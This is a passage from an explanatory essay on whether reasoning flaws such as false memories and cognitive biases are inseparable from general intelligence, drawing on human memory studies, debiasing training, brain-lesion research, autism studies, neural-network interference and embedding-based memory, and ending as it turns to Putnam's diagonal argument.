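The inference requires only that both people appeared with the truck, so it doesn't depend on the couches, either. A mind that linked the scenes through the truck and kept their other details separate would reach the same conclusion without the error. Carpenter and Schacter suggest that people bind more of the two scenes together than the question requires. If so, that would be how human memory performs the inference, and another system might do it differently.

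Some people may also combine memories differently. In a follow-up, *Flexible Retrieval Mechanisms Supporting Successful Inference*, older adults did not show the increase in misplaced details. Carpenter and Schacter's *False Memories, False Preferences* reports that in younger adults, the same kind of recombination can also bias later decisions by attaching the reward from one event to another.

### Whether better generalisers misremember more

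If false memories are a side effect of generalising, people who generalise well might have more of them. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) predicted this in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* but found no sign of it. They gave 202 young adults the word lists and six other tasks. Four measures assessed generalisation, including an inference task like Carpenter and Schacter's and a test of sorting new cartoon animals into learned categories. Another four assessed memory for specifics, such as telling a studied picture of a cat from a picture of a similar cat.

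On average, participants recalled 38.7 of the 50 real words and 2.13 of the 5 lures. Better generalisers recalled slightly *fewer* lures ($r = -0.15$), as did people with better memory for specifics ($r = -0.22$). The two skills were strongly correlated ($r = 0.66$). When Warner and colleagues controlled for memory for specifics, generalisation was almost unrelated to false recall but still predicted better recall of the real words.

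This is consistent with Carpenter and Schacter, who compared different occasions within the same people. Most people make more typing mistakes when they speed up, but the fastest typists may still make fewer mistakes than slower ones. Similarly, each inference might make a person more likely to misremember some details, while people with precise memories might still remember most details correctly however often they infer.

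The correlations are weak, and five lures per person is a coarse measure. Memory for specifics accounts for only about 5% of the variation in false recall. Still, if generalising well required false memories of this kind, we would expect better generalisers to have more of them, but they had no more than anyone else.

### Amnesia and superior memory

People with amnesia have lost much of the ability to retain new experiences, so Schacter and colleagues (1996) could check whether the errors had disappeared as well. They compared 12 amnesic patients with 12 people of similar age, education and intelligence. The table shows how often each group said that a word had been on a list.

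| Type of word | Amnesic patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Word from a list | 50% | 84% |
| Similar word from a list they never heard | 34% | 18% |
| Lure for a list they heard | 59% | 86% |
| Lure for a list they never heard | 43% | 29% |

The patients falsely recognised fewer lures, but they also guessed "yes" more often to words unrelated to the lists, so subtracting those guesses gives a fairer comparison. Hearing a list raised the patients' "yes" rate by 16 percentage points for both the words on it and its lure. In the comparison group, the rate rose by 66 points for the words and 57 for the lure. Schacter and colleagues conclude that accurate and false recognition depend on the same kind of information about what the words mean and how they are associated.

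The shared-mechanism version predicts this result, but amnesia is too broad an impairment to test it well. A healthy person who wore earplugs during the lists would also lose both the real words and the lures, because they didn't take in the lists. Showing that the errors and the ability are inseparable would require a more selective loss.

The patients were also more prone to some errors. In free recall, they produced about as many lures as the comparison group (29% against 33%) but only half as many real words. Schacter and colleagues also discuss a 1973 experiment by Cermak and others in which a single related word preceded each test word, such as *table* before *chair*. The amnesic patients made more false recognitions than other people in that experiment. The proposed explanation is that a healthy person who remembers hearing *table* can use that memory to reject *chair*, whereas remembering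 the theme of a list of fifteen related words encourages the error.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory are at the other extreme. They can say what they did on almost any date since childhood, and they are right 97% of the time where researchers can check the details. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) tested 20 of them against 38 other people. The two groups falsely recognised almost the same share of lures, 70.3% and 70.8%. After reading an account of a photographed crime with six false details planted in it, the people with superior memory accepted more of the false details, 2.65 on average against 1.92. Four of the 20 said in a questionnaire that they had seen footage of the crash of United Flight 93, though no such footage exists.

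Twenty people is a small sample, but Patihis told National Geographic that this would have mattered more if one group had shown no false memories at all. A larger difficulty is that these people get average scores on laboratory memory tests that don't involve their own lives, so their gift may not apply to word lists. A 2024 review, *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, also finds that they strongly overactivate the brain regions that other people use for autobiographical memories. They may be using the ordinary human system more intensely, in which case we should expect them to make the ordinary errors.

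In the same study, people with superior memory correctly recognised 76.6% of the real words, compared with 64.8% for the others, but they did not falsely recognise more lures. This result counts against the idea that remembering more must come with more false memories.

In *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long lists years after hearing them but struggled with metaphors and abstract ideas. Shereshevsky once memorised a table of numbers without noticing that they followed a simple sequence. His case suggests that a memory full of particulars can get in the way of generalising. But he also had unusually vivid synaesthesia, in which sounds produced colours and tastes. That might explain his difficulties equally well, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

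### Concepts shared between tasks

The psychologist Sebastian Musslick and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen have studied a similar problem with concepts. When two tasks use the same internal representation, a system learns them faster, but the tasks interfere if it performs them at the same time.

For example, imagine a machine with a light on its left and another on its right. It has to name the colour of the left light aloud and press a button that matches the colour of the right one. The machine could learn to recognise colours once and use the result for both tasks. Let $(1,0)$ stand for red and $(0,1)$ for green, and suppose that the shared part of the machine adds up whatever comes in:

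$$h = x_{\text{left}} + x_{\text{right}}.$$

If only the left light is on and it is red, then $h = (1,0)$ and the machine correctly says "red". But $h = (1,1)$ both when the left light is red and the right is green, and when the left is green and the right is red. The machine should say "red" in the first case and "green" in the second, but the part that controls its voice receives the same signal in both. Training cannot fix this, because $h$ does not record which colour was on which side.

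The machine would not confuse the two lights if it had a separate colour recogniser for each, but it would have more to learn. Suppose it needs 1,000 examples to learn to recognise colours and 50 more for each task to learn to connect them to a response. Two tasks then take 1,100 examples with a shared recogniser and 2,100 with separate ones. Twenty tasks take 2,000 and 21,000 respectively.

*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes this as a basic trade-off in neural networks, where learning and generalising more efficiently makes it harder to do several things at once. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in experiments with deep networks. Sharing representations between tasks made the networks learn faster but multitask worse. Adding tasks increased the potential for interference, while making the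 tasks harder increased the benefit of sharing.

However, the machine can avoid the errors by dealing with the left light first and then the right one. The only drawback is that this takes longer. Being unable to do two things at once is a limit, but it causes errors only when a system tries to do both at once.

A footnote in *Navigating the Trade-Off* mentions another solution, which is to run different tasks on separate copies of the trained network. The machine could learn from 1,100 examples with a shared recogniser, then use one copy for each light. This needs twice as much hardware but keeps the fast learning. People can't duplicate their visual cortex, so the trade-off is much harder for them to avoid than for software.

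Interference also occurs between tasks that come one after another. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) describes a program that stores recurring chunks of a sequence and builds larger chunks from them. It learns faster than a fresh copy when it moves to an environment with many of the same chunks, but does worse at first when few of them recur. Similarly, in *The effects of episodic context on memory integration*, people remembered pairs that shared an item less well than pairs that did not, although the shared items make inferences between pairs possible.

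### How many things a mind can hold at once

People can keep only a few items in mind at a time, and can see at a glance how many dots are on a page only if there are very few. In *Curse of Compositionality*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue that these limits arise because the human mind is optimised for "efficient generalization, at the expense of processing capacity". A later draft with Richard Lewis, *No Coincidence, George*, is named after the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that several seemingly different abilities have a limit of around seven items.

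A *compositional* representation builds a whole from reusable parts. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty parts are enough to represent a hundred kinds of object, including ones the mind has never seen. But a red square and a green circle together activate "red", "green", "square" and "circle", and so do a green square and a red circle. This is the same ambiguity as with the two lights, and researchers call it the *binding problem*. It gets worse quickly. If $n$ objects all differ in colour and shape, there are

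$$n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$$

ways of matching the colours to the shapes. That is 2 ways for two objects, 24 for four and 5,040 for seven. A mind with a dedicated code for each of the hundred combinations would avoid the ambiguity, but what it learned about red squares would tell it nothing about red circles.

Research on AI gives the argument some support. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models of the time could describe complex images but failed at simple tasks with several objects, such as counting them, and attributes these failures to the binding problem. The human limits have rival explanations, though. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank, in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, suggest that working memory is limited because learning to manage it is difficult, even when the brain has room for more.

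Whatever the cause in humans, the limit need not be near seven. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six open language models to repeat strings of digits. People can repeat about seven digits on average, while the models were nearly perfect at fifty. Both do worse when they have to reverse the digits, with people managing about five and most of the models between 11 and 20.

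A language model keeps a separate representation of each digit and marks it with its position, which solves this part of the binding problem. But in the standard design, the model compares every item with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The available computing power therefore limits how much text the model can hold.

### Labels, records and what they cost

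If these errors come from losing track of which parts belong together, keeping better track should reduce them, and in people it does to some extent. Readers of the sentence "the karate champion hit the cinder block" often remember reading that the block broke. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (2021) reports that people make fewer such errors when they imagine the action, which counts slightly against the view that imagination and false memory cannot be separated. *Can we learn from errors?* (2022) describes an experiment on the word lists in which a test followed by the right answers corrected false memories better than studying the lists again. Both remedies take effort, and the second requires somebody who knows the right answers.

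Researchers can test the idea more cleanly in machines. Many AI systems store each piece of text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) embedded 24 of the standard word lists and counted a word as recognised if it was close enough to the words on a list. When the threshold was just strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the system still falsely recognised 58.3% of the lures, although nobody had designed it to make human-like mistakes.

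Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55%, but the close match shouldn't count for much. In the experiments above, the false recognition rate for people without memory problems ranged from about 70% to 86%, and a second system they tested had a rate of only 20.8%. It matters more that the error appears at all in a system with no brain and no evolutionary history.

Their follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), proves that a system of this kind cannot remove the error by adjusting its threshold. Suppose that the score of a word is $s(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is its embedding and $w$ represents the question. Suppose also that the lure $c$ is a weighted average of the words on the list, $c = \sum_i a_i x_i$, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Then

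$$s(c) = \sum_i a_i\, s(x_i) \geq \min_i s(x_i).$$

If *bed* scores 0.9, *dream* scores 0.8 and *sleep* is halfway between them, *sleep* scores 0.85. Any threshold low enough to accept both *bed* and *dream* also accepts the lure, *sleep*. Real lures are not exact averages, but the result holds if they are close enough, and Barman and colleagues confirmed that all 24 were.

The theorem applies to systems that decide only by closeness in meaning and have to accept every real word. Barman and colleagues also tested systems that work differently. A keyword search never accepted a lure, but its results agreed with those of a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries, so it lost most of the usefulness of such a memory. A small language model that could reread the list also rejected every lure, but in a separate retrieval test its accuracy fell from nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competing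 items to close to zero with more than 200.

They conclude that none of the architectures they tested represents meaning without interference. But their theorem doesn't cover systems that can check an exact record, and there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't have both embeddings and such a record. It could use the embeddings to answer "What was the list about?" and the record to answer "Was *sleep* on it?" In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the same researchers allow that hybrid systems might reduce the errors and keep much of the benefit.

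A text record would take little storage. A person who hears 20,000 words a day for 80 years hears 584 million words, or about 3.5 gigabytes at six bytes per word. Video would take far more space. The machine would also have to recognise which questions require checking the record, since checking it every time would be slow.

De Langis and colleagues gave six models twelve of the word lists and then asked about individual words. The larger model in each of the three families correctly rejected between 98.9% and 100% of the lures, compared with about 30% for people. The smaller models rejected 68% to 93%. The comparison with people isn't fair, because the lists stayed in the models' input the whole time, which gave them a complete record to consult. But the results do show that a system can organise language by meaning and almost never make this error.

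Knowledge that a model absorbed in training is harder to protect from error because the model has no list to reread. In *The Price of Meaning*, a small language model answered every question correctly when fewer than 50 similar facts surrounded the answer, but only 11% when there were more than 1,000. Some of the difference may be because the questions with more similar facts were also harder in other ways.

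Skills can overwrite each other too. Holton and colleagues devised a task to measure this. A network learns where on a dial each of six plants belongs in summer and in winter, with the winter position always a fixed angle from the summer one. It then learns new plants with a different angle, and finally returns to the first set. If the first angle was 90 degrees and the second 150, a network that now places the original plants' summer and winter positions 150 degrees apart has overwritten the old rule with the new one. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) both use this test and conclude that giving each task its own module helps only under some conditions. Whether it helps depends on the dimensionality of the network's representations, which is roughly how many independent ways its internal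 activity can vary.

Engineers can also protect old skills by holding the relevant connections nearly fixed. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that doing this strongly almost froze a network's internal representations, which can restrict what it learns later. Replay, in which the network keeps practising on examples from earlier tasks, preserved the old skills while letting the representations change. Replay requires storing those examples and using computation to process them again.

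## People who lack a common reasoning flaw, and what else changes

If one mechanism produced both an error and an ability in humans, few people would have the ability without making the error. Psychologists have compared students who differ in intelligence, trained people to avoid particular biases, and studied patients whose brain injuries changed how they make decisions. Some also argue that autistic people are less prone to several common biases.

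### What a dissociation can show

In a *single dissociation*, a person lacks one capacity and keeps another. In a *double dissociation*, a second person shows the reverse pattern. Neuropsychologists usually want a double dissociation before they infer that two capacities depend on different mechanisms. By analogy, a car's starter motor and radio run off the same battery, but the starter needs more current. If the battery is weak, the starter fails while the radio still plays, and a driver might wrongly conclude that they have separate power supplies. A second car with a working starter and a silent radio would be harder to explain by a weak battery, because no level of charge produces that pattern.

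If one process produced both a bias and an ability, and the bias depended on it more heavily, mild damage to that process might remove only the bias. One clear case of this would be enough to show that the flaw is separable from the ability, though not that the two have different mechanisms. A person with the flaw but not the ability shows only that having the flaw doesn't guarantee having the ability.

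A flaw and an ability can disappear together without sharing a mechanism. A single stroke may damage two neighbouring brain areas that have unrelated functions. Losing an ability can also remove the opportunity for an error, as amnesia may do with false recognition. People who can't read never misread road signs, but that doesn't mean fluent readers must misread some.

### Bias and intelligence

In seven studies, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. They included anchoring, framing effects, the conjunction fallacy and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people did tend to avoid four other biases:

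| Bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Preferring a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10 |
| Probability matching | Guessing "green" 70% of the time because a light is green 70% of the time |
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable |
| Matching bias | Testing a rule by checking the cards it mentions, and not the ones that could refute it |

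Probability matching is a clear mistake. If green comes up 70% of the time, someone who guesses "green" 70% of the time is right in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases, while someone who always guesses "green" is right in 70%.

A likely reason for the difference is that the second kind of problem contains everything a careful person needs to notice the trap. For instance, both bowls are in view. Many of the experiments on the first kind show each participant only one version of a problem, so a clever participant who would spot an inconsistency between two wordings never sees the other wording. According to *What intelligence tests miss*, an article published by the British Psychological Society (BPS), biases such as framing and anchoring are quite independent of intelligence in these experiments.

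Those designs don't show which people the wording affected, which is a drawback for studying separability. Suppose 50% of participants gamble when they read about gains and 70% of a different group gamble when they read about losses. The wording has made a difference of 20 percentage points, but each participant read only one version. If the difference is the same among the most and the least able students, high ability can evidently coexist with the bias, though the result doesn't identify anyone who lacks it.

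Research on *myside bias*, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own side, comes closer because it can measure the bias in each person. On one task that Stanovich and colleagues (2013) describe, people tended to produce more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of this bias was unrelated to cognitive ability. They report very little relation to intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. If so, there should be brilliant people with a strong myside bias and people of ordinary intelligence with hardly any, and the bias doesn't seem to contribute to unusual ability.

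Much of this research used university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population, which makes correlations smaller. A correlation also can't show the contribution of something everybody has. Every runner in a race has a heart, so having one doesn't predict who wins, even though nobody could run without it. If every human mind relied equally on the same bias-producing process, intelligence could still vary for other reasons, and its correlation with the process would be zero.

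Outside the laboratory, though, more biased people seem to do worse. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work and reports that less biased decision makers are better at planning and solving problems and have a lower risk of alcohol and drug use. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) adds that people who are bad at making decisions are more likely to go bankrupt. Schooling or family background may explain some of this, but if avoiding biases greatly reduced general ability, we would expect the opposite pattern.

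### Training people to avoid a bias

Training studies are closer to the test in the first section, since they compare the same people before and after an attempt to remove a flaw. Morewedge and colleagues tried two kinds of training, a half-hour video and a computer game that took about an hour. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that invite biased thinking. After each level, the player learns how biased those decisions were and how to avoid the mistakes, then practises on new problems.

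The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the *bias blind spot* (seeing oneself as less biased than others) and the *fundamental attribution error* (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation is responsible). The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people share one's own thoughts and feelings. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training and the tests on the same day, as did 238 in the second. Of these, 196 and 192 took a follow-up test 8 or 12 weeks later.

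Immediately after playing, people scored 46% lower on the bias tests in the first experiment and 32% lower in the second. At the follow-up, the reductions were 35% and 24%. Psychologists often express such changes as $d$, roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and count 0.8 as large. For individual biases, the game's $d$ ranged from 0.70 to 1.51 immediately after playing and from 0.54 to 1.05 at the follow-up. The experiments had no untrained group for comparison, so part of the improvement may come from taking a similar test twice. But practice alone can't explain why the game worked better than the video for most of the biases.

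The improvement also carried over to forms of confirmation bias that the game didn't cover. The test included six forms, and the game covered three of them. People at first improved about equally on those three ($d = 0.78$) and the other three ($d = 0.79$), and two months later the gain on the other three was still 0.65. They seem to have learned something more general than how to answer particular puzzles.

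A harder test is whether people use the training when nobody reminds them of it. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave the first game to business students in Paris. In one of their courses, the students also had to solve an apparently unrelated case about whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without failures. Only the two graphs together showed that failure was almost certain in the cold weather of the race, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, on which the case was modeled.

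Among 290 students, 72.2% of those who had not yet played the game wrongly decided to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had, a relative reduction of 19%. (The original abstract gave 29%, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%.) Students who had played more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the previous 11 days, although only 57 students had played that long ago.

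The students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case. The difference was larger among these students, with 50% of those already trained and 86% of those not yet trained choosing to race. The training helped, but most trained students in the full sample still got the case wrong.

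### Whether training has a cost

Critics of such training have argued since the 1990s that it could damage judgment by interfering with useful heuristics. These two studies can't rule that out. Morewedge and colleagues tested only people's biases and their knowledge of biases. Sellier and colleagues measured a decision in which the bias was harmful. Trained students were also less confident in their answers, which is reasonable when most of the answers are wrong. Testing whether they had become too cautious would require a second case in which racing was the right choice.

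*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses at the same university. The course taught simple rules, such as ignoring money that one can't get back, and had students practise them on varied examples for a semester. In the tests, students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). In one item, the conclusion was that a law had reduced crime, and the supporting fact was that crime fell by 3% in the following two years.

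Two further items contained reasonable arguments, which students should still accept if they had learned to spot fallacies rather than merely become suspicious of everything.

| Type of argument | Trained students, before and after | Other students, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on past costs | 5.37, 1.41 | 5.53, 5.55 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 5.38, 2.24 | 5.38, 5.65 |
| Ignores that extreme results are usually followed by more average ones | 4.52, 2.04 | 4.74, 4.96 |
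| Infers a cause from a correlation | 4.34, 2.73 | 4.54, 4.65 |
| Reasonable argument about a cause | 4.21, 3.97 | 4.15, 4.24 |
| Reasonable argument for an action | 6.10, 5.88 | 6.17, 6.12 |

The trained students rejected the bad arguments far more firmly and rated the good ones almost as highly as before. The correct rating for the argument from past costs is 1, so the course came close to removing that flaw, at least on this item. (It had no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance events even out, but the students already did well on that item.)

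Sixteen months later, 94 students, including 28 from the course, took a new test. The trained students still did better on all four kinds of bad argument, though some of the gain had faded. They were also a little more sceptical of the reasonable argument for an action, rating it 5.57 on average, while the other students rated it 6.27. Bishop and colleagues leave open whether this is excessive doubt or justified humility.

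The evidence is limited because students chose their own courses, each test had only one item for each bias, and the researchers did not test whether trained students had become slower or less inventive. But it is fairly good evidence that rejecting bad arguments can be separated from accepting good ones. The flaw may have been easy to remove because most students already accepted the rule in simple cases, and the course taught them to recognise where else it applied. The erotetic theory's remedy is similar in that it has people ask one more question before they conclude.

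### Emotional reactions and risky choices

Brain injuries can change a disposition that training might barely touch. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave $20 to each of 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion, 19 people without brain injuries and 7 patients with damage elsewhere. In each of 20 rounds, a player could keep a dollar or stake it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The average return from a stake was therefore

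$$0.5 \times \$0 + 0.5 \times \$2.50 = \$1.25.$$

A player who always bet would finish with $25 on average, compared with $20 for a player who never did, and would have only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

| Group | Staked, all rounds | Staked after losing | Staked after winning | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas (15) | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
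| No brain injury (19) | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere (7) | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

Turning down a good bet may just reflect a preference for caution, but becoming more reluctant to bet after a loss is harder to defend, because one toss of a fair coin doesn't affect the next. The patients with damage to emotion-related brain areas did not show this flaw.

Luck exaggerated these patients' financial advantage, so their choices are better evidence than their earnings. Someone who bets in a fraction $p$ of the rounds finishes with $20 + 5p$ dollars on average. That is $24.19 for these patients and $22.88 for people without injuries, so the patients' choices account for only about $1.30 of the $2.90 difference.

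All 15 of Shiv and colleagues' patients had done poorly on another test, the *Iowa gambling task*. The player draws cards from four decks without knowing the odds. Two decks pay $100 a card but sometimes impose such heavy fines that ten cards lose $250 on average. The other two pay $50 a card with smaller fines, so ten cards gain $250 on average. Most healthy players gradually move to the second pair. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, tend to keep choosing the first pair. Eight of the 15 patients had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with that area.

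This is some of the best evidence for the shared-mechanism version of the claim about AGI. A strong reaction to losses leads people to refuse good bets when they know the odds, but it may also steer them away from bad decks when they don't. Patients who have lost this reaction do better when the odds are known and worse when they are unknown, and daily life seems more like the latter. Baba Shiv told Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2005) that people with such injuries typically lose their jobs and their friends.

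Reduced sensitivity to losses can accompany other problems too. *Reduced loss aversion in pathological gambling and alcohol dependence* (Genauck, Quester and colleagues, 2017) compared 19 pathological gamblers and 15 people dependent on alcohol with 17 healthy people. It found less *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, in these disorders. The study can't show whether the disorder or the reduced loss aversion came first, but it suggests that lacking a common bias doesn't always make people better decision makers.

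The patients in the coin game had probably not become better reasoners, though. The game rewarded anyone who always bet, whatever their reason, and Shiv and colleagues mention earlier evidence that such patients take risks even when the losses are catastrophic. If tails had paid $1.50, a bet would have returned 75 cents on average, and the best policy would have been never to play. A patient who kept betting would then have been too reckless rather than too cautious. The experiment did not include a bad bet like this, so it can't distinguish good judgment from indifference to losses.

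A better reasoner could also do well on both tests by responding to losses only when they are informative. Players in the Iowa task don't know the odds, so a heavy fine is evidence that the deck is bad, whereas players in the coin game already know the odds and learn nothing about the coin from a lost toss. Volz and Hertwig (2016) similarly conclude that whether an emotion is rational depends on how well it fits the environment. Human brains may use the same reaction in both situations, but the two tasks don't require conflicting policies.

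### Loss aversion without the amygdala

A more selective case involves the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that is important for fear. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs studied two people who had lost it on both sides. A simple model of loss aversion says that a person accepts an even chance of winning $G$ or losing $L$ if

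$$0.5\,G - 0.5\,\lambda L > 0.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, losses and gains count equally. Most people turn down a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $150, even though it is worth $25 on average. In the model, a $\lambda$ above 1.33 accounts for this refusal. The two patients had much less loss aversion than similar healthy people, but still responded normally to changes in the average value and riskiness of the bets.

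This looks like a single dissociation between a bias and the ability to weigh up a gamble. It is stronger evidence of preserved ability than the coin game, because a player who accepted every bet wouldn't respond to a bet's value. But it comes from two people and concerns one narrow ability. It doesn't show whether they would recognise a danger in time.

Losing the amygdala does not remove every bias about losses. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested 34-year-old twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. In a typical round, a player received €50 and chose between a sure amount and a 20% chance of keeping all €50. The instructions described the sure amount as keeping €10 half the time and as losing €40 the other half. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the gamble is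 also worth €10 on average.

Twenty healthy women gambled about 23 percentage points more often when the choice was described in terms of losses rather than gains. The twins showed nearly the same framing effect, at 15 and 18 points. They also seemed more willing to gamble overall, though with two patients this was only a statistical trend. Together with the 2010 study of loss aversion, the result suggests that loss aversion and the framing effect can occur separately, but the two studies tested different patients. The disease also begins before birth, so other parts of the twins' brains may have taken over some of the amygdala's functions.

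### Insight problems after frontal damage

Some injuries seem to help people see a solution that others miss. Reverberi and colleagues (2005), in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, gave people false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The task was to make each equation true by moving one stick. A hard example is

$$\text{VI} = \text{VI} + \text{VI}.$$

The solution is to take the upright stick from the plus sign and lay it flat, which gives VI = VI = VI. Many people never think of this because they assume an equation has only one equals sign. Reverberi and colleagues found that 43% of 23 healthy people could solve the hardest problems. They also tested 35 patients with frontal lobe damage, and 82% of those with damage towards the side of the lobes could solve them.

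The researchers had predicted this surprising result. They were testing the theory that the side part of the frontal cortex narrows the options to those that seem suitable for a task, so people with damage there should consider more options, including the unusual one that works. The groups were small, and the difference had to exceed what chance would explain by only a little to count as significant, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

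If the theory is right, the healthy people failed because they ruled out strange moves, such as changing the equals sign. Ruling these out saves time on almost every other equation, so the habit is closer to the inductive biases in the previous sections than to a fallacy. The patients ruled out fewer moves, which happens to help on these puzzles.

Other research suggests that such damage usually seriously impairs other abilities. Bieth and colleagues cite several studies in which patients with prefrontal damage did worse on creative tasks. Neuroscience News' *Critical Hub for Logical Thinking Identified* reports that a University College London study linked a network in the right frontal lobe to both reasoning and *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. These findings come from different patients, whose injuries may have covered areas with several functions. They don't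 show that the ability to solve ordinary problems requires overlooking the second equals sign. A healthy person who hears the solution once can solve similar puzzles afterwards without losing any other ability.

### Autism and the claim of enhanced rationality

Autistic people differ from non-autistic people in how they communicate and interact socially, and often have focused interests and repetitive routines. In a review, *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*, Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli (2021) argued that autistic people are also less susceptible to a range of cognitive biases. If that is right, and their general reasoning ability is at least as good, then a large group of people would show that these biases can be reduced without weakening general reasoning, and without injury or training.

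Several experiments support the claim. *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* lists studies in which autistic people were less prone than others to the sunk-cost effect, framing effects and the conjunction fallacy. *Understanding responses of people with ASD (autism spectrum disorder) in diverse reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Farmer and colleagues on the decoy effect, in which an unattractive extra option influenced the choices of autistic adults less than those of other adults.

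De Martino and colleagues (2008) suggested that autistic people's choices in framing experiments were more consistent because emotional context affected them less, and that the same difference might contribute to social difficulties. A shared mechanism of this kind makes some sense, because wording often carries a hint in conversation. A friend who says "you'd lose €40" may be advising against the sure option, while the same words in an experiment mean nothing extra. But the proposal goes well beyond the data, since many other causes could produce an association between a smaller framing effect and social differences.

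According to a broader theory, autistic people rely less on fast intuition and more on slow deliberation. *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* reports two studies that fit this theory, using questionnaires and reasoning problems. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Some earlier studies found that autistic people answered more of these questions correctly.

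Later work has made the difference look less certain. Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, point out that many studies used these famous puzzles without asking whether participants had seen them before. They also describe four large studies that found no reliable link between autism and performance on reasoning tests once researchers accounted for cognitive ability. If one group includes more people who are good at puzzles, it will look more rational for reasons unrelated to autism.

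Studies of autistic people using a task with coloured beads have produced conflicting results. The experimenter draws beads from one of two jars, which hold two colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60, and the participant decides when to guess which jar it is. *Paranoia and Data-Gathering Biases in Autism* describes one study in which autistic adolescents asked for more beads than others did, and another in which autistic participants asked for fewer. In the second study, a third of the autistic participants decided on very little evidence, and none of the comparison group did.

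Neither pattern is simply the more rational one. If the jars are equally likely at the start, a single bead makes one of them 60% likely, and three beads of the same colour make it

$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.4^3} \approx 77\%$$

likely. How sure a person should be before guessing depends on what a mistake costs and how much trouble it is to wait.

Bastan and colleagues compared 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults matched for age, gender and non-verbal reasoning, using an updated seven-question version of the bat-and-ball test. The autistic participants rated themselves as less intuitive, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they reasoned. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, so a modest difference in averages may still exist. Even then, many people in each group would show more bias than many in the other.

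## Mathematical limits on error-free general reasoning

The claim that a general intelligence without reasoning flaws is impossible needs a proof, since studies of people can't establish it. Several theorems look like candidates, and most of them work by constructing a question from the system that has to answer it.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find rules that determine how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that the project could not succeed. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took its goal to be a universal learning machine, which must eventually detect any pattern that a computer program can generate and must make predictions that a computer can calculate. Putnam proved that no machine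 meets both conditions.

The proof works by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction. For example, the predictor might always guess whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie.

| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

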